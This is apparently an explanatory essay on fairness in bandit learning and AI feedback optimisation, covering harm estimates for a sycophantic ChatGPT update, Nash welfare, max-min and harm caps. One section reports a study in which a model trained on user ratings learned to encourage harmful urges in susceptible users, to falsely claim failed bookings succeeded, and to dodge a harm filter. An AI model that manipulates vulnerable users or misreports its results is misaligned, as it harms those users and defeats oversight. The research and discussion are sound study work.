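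Nobody has published an estimate of the share of users the update harmed. In October 2025, Platformer reported OpenAI's estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% express suicidal intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. These estimates include signs of distress or attachment from any cause, and they date from six months after the update.

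The Decoder cites a New York Times investigation that found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalised and three died. The cases aren't limited to the April update, and a count of known cases can't show how common such crises are or how many the chatbot caused.

### When the model can recognise susceptible users

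A language model can also harm a small group because it can tell the group's members apart from other users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* tested this by training a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist about harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a few gave them when the model encouraged their urges.

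Each conversation included background on the user. The susceptible users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned this when the backgrounds didn't describe the susceptible users as gullible, as long as something distinguished them.

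A pooled learner would not have singled out susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. Sensible advice gets a good rating from half of each group, while encouragement gets one from 90% of susceptible users and 10% of the rest. Encouraging everyone would lower the rate of good ratings from 50% to about 12%, so a pooled learner would give everyone sensible advice. A learner that recognises the susceptible users can raise the rate to 50.8% by encouraging only them. Because the reward counts the harm as a success, information about the user causes the harm here, whatever the size of the majority.

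Such targeting is hard to detect with standard tests. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing in safety training data didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the total.

The researchers also tried using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in another setting the trained model learned a harmful behavior that the filter missed. The model was supposed to book tickets, but the booking system failed. It learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, but when the filter was used, it learned to talk them out of booking instead.

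All the users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens with real people. It does suggest that feedback from users differs from feedback from paid raters. A model usually has no information about the raters who will judge its responses, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users, however, reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, and chatbots that remember earlier conversations have even more information about them. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

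## What other goals can the learner be given, and what do they cost?

When everyone must get the same policy, records of each group's results help the minority only if the learner stops maximising the average. The policy can still be a lottery. Let p be the probability of getting option B, the same for everyone. In the running example, the success rates are then:

- majority: 0.50 + 0.10p
- minority: 0.50 − 0.20p
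- average: 0.50 + 0.04p

Over a million rounds, moving everyone from B to A produces 40,000 more successes in the minority and 80,000 fewer in the majority. Anyone who prefers A on these figures must value a minority member's success at least twice as highly as a majority member's.

### Six goals, one example

| Goal | p | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.540 |
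| Highest Nash product of rewards | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.540 |
| Equal say for each person | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.532 |
| Highest average, with the minority's loss capped at 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.45 | 0.510 |
| Max-min | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Nash bargaining from the status quo | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

The max-min goal is to make the worst-off group's reward as high as possible. For any p above 0, the minority is worst off and its reward falls as p rises, so the learner chooses A. *Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* (2025) applies this goal to dividing items among people over many rounds, and scores the learner by the lowest total that anyone accumulates. A person who does badly in one round of that problem can catch up later, unlike a patient who gets only one treatment.

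The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies everyone's expected rewards together. With one factor per person, maximising it is the same as maximising

(0.50 + 0.10p)^0.8 × (0.50 − 0.20p)^0.2

This rises from 0.500 at p = 0 to 0.522 at p = 1, so the learner gives everyone B. Hossain and colleagues describe the Nash product as a middle ground between the average, which is unfair to minorities, and max-min, which is "too extreme". Here it leads to the same choice as the average.

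Nash bargaining also uses a product, but it multiplies people's gains over what they would have without an agreement. It rules out any policy that leaves someone below that level. If that level is the status quo, it rules out every p above 0, so the learner stays with A.

Bargaining is more useful when there are more options. Suppose option C has a success rate of 0.50 for the majority and 0.60 for the minority. Nash bargaining with one factor per person then gives C to 73% of people and B to 27%, which raises the majority's rate to 0.527 and the minority's to 0.52. A learner that maximises the average would still give everyone B.

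Equal say comes from Caiata, Blair and Larson's *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026). Each person controls an equal share of the probability and assigns it to their favourite option, so B gets 80%. Caiata et al. argue that a good second choice doesn't make up for never getting one's first. If one child always gets the second-best car seat while another alternates between the best and the worst, their totals may be equal, but only the second child ever gets the best seat. However, the rule doesn't account for how much is at stake, so B would still get 80% even if it failed for every member of the minority.

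These results also depend on whether the learner counts people or groups. If the majority and the minority each count once, A scores higher than B on both goals. The Nash product is 0.25 under A and 0.18 under B, and the unweighted average of the two groups' rates is 0.50 under A and 0.45 under B.

### Why the baseline decides the Nash result

Let a be everyone's success rate under A, and Δ the difference between the two options' averages. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of the Nash product to zero gives

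p = a × Δ / (g × h)

with p limited to the range from 0 to 1. In the running example, this is 0.50 × 0.04 / (0.10 × 0.20), which is exactly 1. With a slightly smaller majority, the learner would mix the options. B would get 62.5% at a majority share of 75%, 25% at a share of 70% and nothing at the break-even share of two thirds. The Nash product therefore has the same threshold as the average, but the learner moves from A to B gradually instead of all at once.

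The formula includes a, which cancelled out of the break-even share but matters here because the product depends on proportional changes in reward. Measured from zero, B raises the majority's reward by 20% and lowers the minority's by 40%. Suppose 25% of people would succeed with no service at all, and the learner counts only successes above that level. B then raises the majority's reward from 0.25 to 0.35, or 40%, and lowers the minority's from 0.25 to 0.05, or 80%. The best p falls to one half, although nobody's outcome has changed.

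| Level from which rewards are measured | Best p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 |
| 0.50 (the status quo) | 0 |

*Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) lists among the advantages of Nash welfare that multiplying all rewards by the same constant doesn't change the best policy. Adding or subtracting a constant does change it. Whoever picks the zero point therefore decides what people are entitled to before anyone bargains, and in the running example that choice determines the result.

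### Algorithms that maximise Nash welfare

Hossain and colleagues apply the Nash product to their ten-person example, in which the first option benefits four people and the second benefits the other six. The product is highest when the learner chooses the second option 60% of the time. This benefits 5.2 people per round on average, compared with 6 for always choosing the majority's option and 5 for the equal split that max-min requires. The learner mixes the two options because choosing only one would leave some people with nothing, and a single zero makes the product zero.

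They adapted three standard algorithms, all of which receive a separate reward from every person in every round:

- Explore-First tries each option a fixed number of times, estimates every person's average reward from each one, and then keeps using the probabilities that maximise the estimated Nash product.
- Epsilon-greedy, with a shrinking ε, uses the best probabilities according to its current estimates whenever it isn't exploring.
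- UCB chooses the probabilities that maximise the estimated Nash product plus a bonus for options it has rarely tried.

A learner that serves one person at a time could do something similar by using an average for each group, if its records include group labels.

Regret here means lost Nash product. Hossain and colleagues proved that it grows roughly like T^(2/3) for the first two algorithms and √T for UCB, where T is the number of rounds. No algorithm can improve on √T in general. The bonus in their UCB makes the best probabilities hard to compute. In *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*, Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen (2022) solved this problem by raising each person's estimated rewards to optimistic values and maximising the product of those, which standard software can do quickly. With N people and K options, their regret bound is about √(NKT) + NK.

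These bounds can look better than they are because a product of many numbers below 1 is tiny. In the ten-person example, the highest possible Nash product is about 0.0012, so a learner that earned nothing for a million rounds would have a regret of only about 1,200. The bound from Jones and colleagues for the same period is about 4,500, even without its constants and logarithmic factors, so it guarantees nothing.

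In *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024) instead used the geometric mean, the Nth root of the product, which stays on the same scale as the rewards. This doesn't change the best policy, but the regret grows like T^((N−1)/N), and they proved that no algorithm can do better. For two people this is still √T, but for ten people it is about 250,000 over a million rounds. The problem is harder because when someone's expected reward is close to zero, a small error in estimating it changes the geometric mean a lot. If rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round and the learner observes only the reward of the option it chose, the regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

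Another line of work also uses the name "Nash regret" but takes the geometric mean over rounds. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, showed that a period of uniform exploration followed by ordinary UCB is close to optimal for this goal. The goal protects people who arrive in rounds when the learner would otherwise choose badly. It wouldn't protect the minority from a pooled learner, because B's expected reward for a random arrival is 0.54 in every round, and giving everyone B maximises the geometric mean as well as the average. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) lists as an open question whether this kind of regret can grow only logarithmically, as ordinary regret can.

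### Minimum guarantees and harm caps

*Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* lets an operator specify how much protection each person gets, which Nash welfare doesn't. The learner maximises total reward, but each person must receive at least a chosen fraction C of the reward from their own best option.

With two options, the paper gives a formula for the best policy. The learner gives the option with the higher total the largest probability that satisfies everyone who prefers the other option:

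p = (1 − C) / (1 − their reward from the favoured option / their reward from their own best option)

Guaranteeing the minority 90% of its best reward gives p = 0.10 / (1 − 0.30/0.50) = 0.25. Capping the minority's loss at 0.05 gives the same policy, because 90% of 0.50 is 0.45.

Guarantees to the two groups can conflict. In the running example, the majority's best reward is 0.60, and at p = 0.25 it gets 0.525, or 87.5% of its best. No policy in this example can guarantee both groups 90% of their best rewards. The highest share that both can be guaranteed is about 88%, at p = 0.29.

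The paper proves that equal guarantees are always possible if C is no more than one divided by the number of options or the number of people, using the smaller number. This is a weak guarantee. With two options, it can be as low as 50%, and the learner could meet that by giving everyone B, which already gives the minority 60% of its best reward. In the paper's test on film ratings from 6,039 people, with 18 genres as the options, the guarantee was only one eighteenth.

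The paper's main algorithm, RewardFairUCB, first tries every option about √T times. It then calculates the best policy from optimistic estimates of what people receive and pessimistic estimates of their best rewards, which makes the guarantee easier to satisfy while the estimates are uncertain. The total reward it loses grows roughly like √T, but its total shortfall from the guarantees can grow faster, like T^(3/4). In the paper's simulations, it lost less total reward than two alternatives but fell further short of the guarantees. Someone mainly concerned about harm might prefer an algorithm that gives up more total reward to stay closer to the guarantees.

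Such errors matter for a small group. Suppose the learner has 100 minority outcomes for each option. Its estimate of the minority's loss then has a standard error of about 0.07. If the estimate is one standard error too low, the learner will set p at 0.38 instead of 0.25, and the minority's real loss will be 0.076 instead of 0.05.

Even an exact cap limits only the group's average loss. At p = 0.25, about 50,000 of the 200,000 minority members who arrive in a million rounds get B, and each of them loses the full 0.20. Good and bad draws even out when the same people face the lottery every round, as in Hossain and colleagues' model, but not when each person arrives once.

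### Measured trade-offs

In the running example, the cap lowers the average from 0.54 to 0.51. The drop is often smaller in experiments with more flexible policies, partly because those policies can treat people differently.

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns policies from existing records while limiting the gap between two groups' rewards. When the estimated gap exceeds the limit during training, the method gives more weight to the lower-scoring group's rewards and less to the other's.

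They applied it to 320,120 records of reminders to collect a prescription, with 12 possible sending times. These are the estimated pickup rates:

| Policy | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original timing | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Optimised without a limit | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Optimised with a limit on the gap | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Both new policies helped both groups, so the limit didn't prevent any harm. It changed which group gained most, reducing women's gain by one percentage point and increasing men's by two.

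Guo and colleagues also ran 15 comparisons on data about drug use, income and school grades. The limit lowered the average reward in six of them, by at most 0.048. It appeared to raise the average in eight, but a constraint cannot improve on the best unconstrained policy, so those gains must reflect imperfect training or chance. This makes the small losses hard to interpret too. In six of the 15 comparisons, the average gap still exceeded the chosen limit.

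Limiting the gap between groups' rewards can cause harm. Suppose option A gives two groups rewards of 0.60 and 0.50, and option B gives them 0.52 and 0.48. A limit of 0.05 on the gap would force the learner to choose B at least 83% of the time, although B is worse for both groups. Guo and colleagues warn that the weight their method places on a group's rewards can become negative, which would mean deliberately making that group worse off.

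*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, by Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), presents an algorithm that instead learns a range of policies with different trade-offs between performance and fairness, and people choose among them afterwards. In a simulation of hiring, policies could treat men and women almost equally with a minor loss of performance. In a simulation of fraud detection, where the rate of fraud differed between continents, the trade-offs were larger.

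The fairness measures also conflicted. One compared every pair of individuals, and another compared each person's decision with those for the most similar people. Policies that did well on one often did badly on the other. When men made up 70% of job applicants instead of half, results were lower on every measure, including performance. Cimpean and colleagues measured equal treatment rather than harm relative to a status quo, so their results are of little use for estimating how much a harm cap would reduce performance.

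FairDICE, a 2025 method for learning a fair policy from existing records, can use a family of goals set by a parameter α. A larger α favours whoever has least more strongly. The method maximises the sum of rewards at α = 0 and the Nash product at α = 1, and it approaches max-min as α grows. In the running example, with each person counted once, the same family of goals gives p = 1 for α = 0 and α = 1, 0.54 for α = 2, 0.23 for α = 5 and 0.11 for α = 10.

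Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, tried to reproduce FairDICE's results and found an error in the code, which the original researchers confirmed. In the robot-control tasks, the error gave every recorded action the same weight, so the method simply imitated its training data. Its apparent fairness in those tasks could not have come from the fairness goal.

The small test problems didn't have this error, and in them a higher α generally produced fairer policies at a slightly lower total reward. In the robot-control tasks, the corrected method was very sensitive to another setting, which controls how closely the method follows the data. Adema and colleagues found no reliable way to choose that setting in advance.

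FairDICE was also trained on records in which 80% of successes were for one objective and 10% for each of two others. Balance was measured with Jain's index, which is 1 when all objectives get the same reward and about 0.51 for an 80/10/10 split. FairDICE reached 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 when the records were balanced. In a simulation with 100 people in five groups, it came close to a fair policy when it learned from random decisions but failed when it learned from strongly biased ones. Repairing a pooled learner using its own records may therefore be difficult, since they contain little data on the options it stopped choosing.

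### The case for the average

The simplest argument for maximising the average is that it does the most good in total. The 80,000 extra failures that A causes in the majority matter too, and they outnumber the 40,000 that it prevents in the minority.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a related argument from impartiality. Someone who didn't know which group they belonged to would choose B, because their chance of success would be 54% under B and 50% under A. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people would protect themselves against ending up worst off. They disagree partly about risk. A drop in the chance of success from 50% to 30% may be acceptable if success means finding an interesting article, but not if it means surviving.

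Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, argue for judging policies by their consequences, without weighting every consequence equally. They object to fixed fairness rules, which can harm the people they are meant to help. For example, risk assessments that ignore gender overestimate how often women reoffend, which can lead to more women being detained.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues illustrate their alternative with a hypothetical programme of free rides to court, based on 22,283 cases in Santa Clara County, California. Offering rides wherever they prevent the most missed hearings per dollar favours people who live near the courthouse. On a budget of $80,000, the county would then spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. They would instead have policymakers state how many missed hearings they would accept for more equal spending,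 and then find the policy that best fits that preference.

A second argument for maximizing the average is that losses even out. A person who loses from one decision may gain from the next, so a society that always picks the option with the highest average could leave nearly everyone better off.

This works if different people lose each time. Suppose a system makes ten decisions like the one in the running example, and each person has an independent 20% chance of being in the harmed minority in each one. About 12% of people then end up worse off than if the system had always chosen A. After 100 such decisions, fewer than one in a thousand do.

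If the same group loses every time, nothing evens out. After ten decisions, each member of the majority has gained one expected success and each member of the minority has lost two. In general, a person who is on the losing side of a fraction m of the decisions gains, on average,

0.10(1 − m) − 0.20m = 0.10 − 0.30m

per decision. This is positive only if m is less than one third, which is one minus the break-even share. So the argument holds for people who lose less than a third of the time, and whether that includes a particular minority is a factual question.

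Some minorities probably lose more often than that. For example, a person who speaks a minority dialect uses it with every speech recogniser and autocomplete system. Later gains also can't compensate a patient who has died.

The majority could also compensate the minority directly, since it gains twice as much as the minority loses. This is possible if the reward is money, but not if it is a patient's recovery, which nobody can transfer to another patient. The goal of maximising the average also doesn't require the learner to arrange any compensation.

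### The case for a no-harm limit, and its difficulty

Setting a no-harm limit means treating it as a more serious wrong to make the minority worse off than to fail to help the majority.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which Caiata and colleagues cite, supports a similar conclusion. It holds that a decision is legitimate only if nobody subject to it could reasonably reject it. People often apply this test by comparing individual objections without adding them up. A minority member would lose 0.20 under B, while a majority member would miss a gain of only 0.10 under A, so the minority member has the stronger objection, however many people are in the majority.

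A strict no-harm limit would block B even if B harmed only one person in 10,000. Among a million people, B would then lead to about 20 fewer successes for the 100 people it harms and about 100,000 more for everyone else. Almost any change makes someone worse off, so a limit that protected every individual would block nearly all changes.

Capping the loss doesn't solve this problem, because a cap of 0.05 still requires p = 0.25, whatever the size of the harmed group. If that group has 100 people, the cap would prevent 15 failures but lead to about 75,000 fewer successes for everyone else.

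Decisions under a no-harm limit also depend on which option came first. If B were already in use, the limit would rule out switching to A, because the switch would lower each majority member's success rate by 0.10. If an earlier system had neglected the minority, a no-harm limit would keep that neglect in place. Max-min doesn't depend on history in this way, but it protects whoever has the lowest success rate, even when a change harms someone else. For example, it would favour a change that lowered the minority's success rate from 0.70 to 0.65 and raised the majority's from 0.50 to 0.60.

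A compromise is to give losses extra weight without making them an absolute barrier. If each unit of the minority's loss counts w times as much as a unit of the majority's gain, the learner chooses B when the majority's share is above wh/(g + wh):

| Weight on the minority's loss | Majority share above which the learner chooses B |
|---|---|
| 1 (the average) | 67% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.5% |
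| No limit (strict no-harm rule) | never |

With a weight of 10, the learner would choose A in the running example, but it would choose B if B harmed only one person in 10,000. The weight could be higher for a death than for a missed click. Someone still has to choose the weight, and with any finite weight, the benefits to a large enough majority can outweigh a serious harm.
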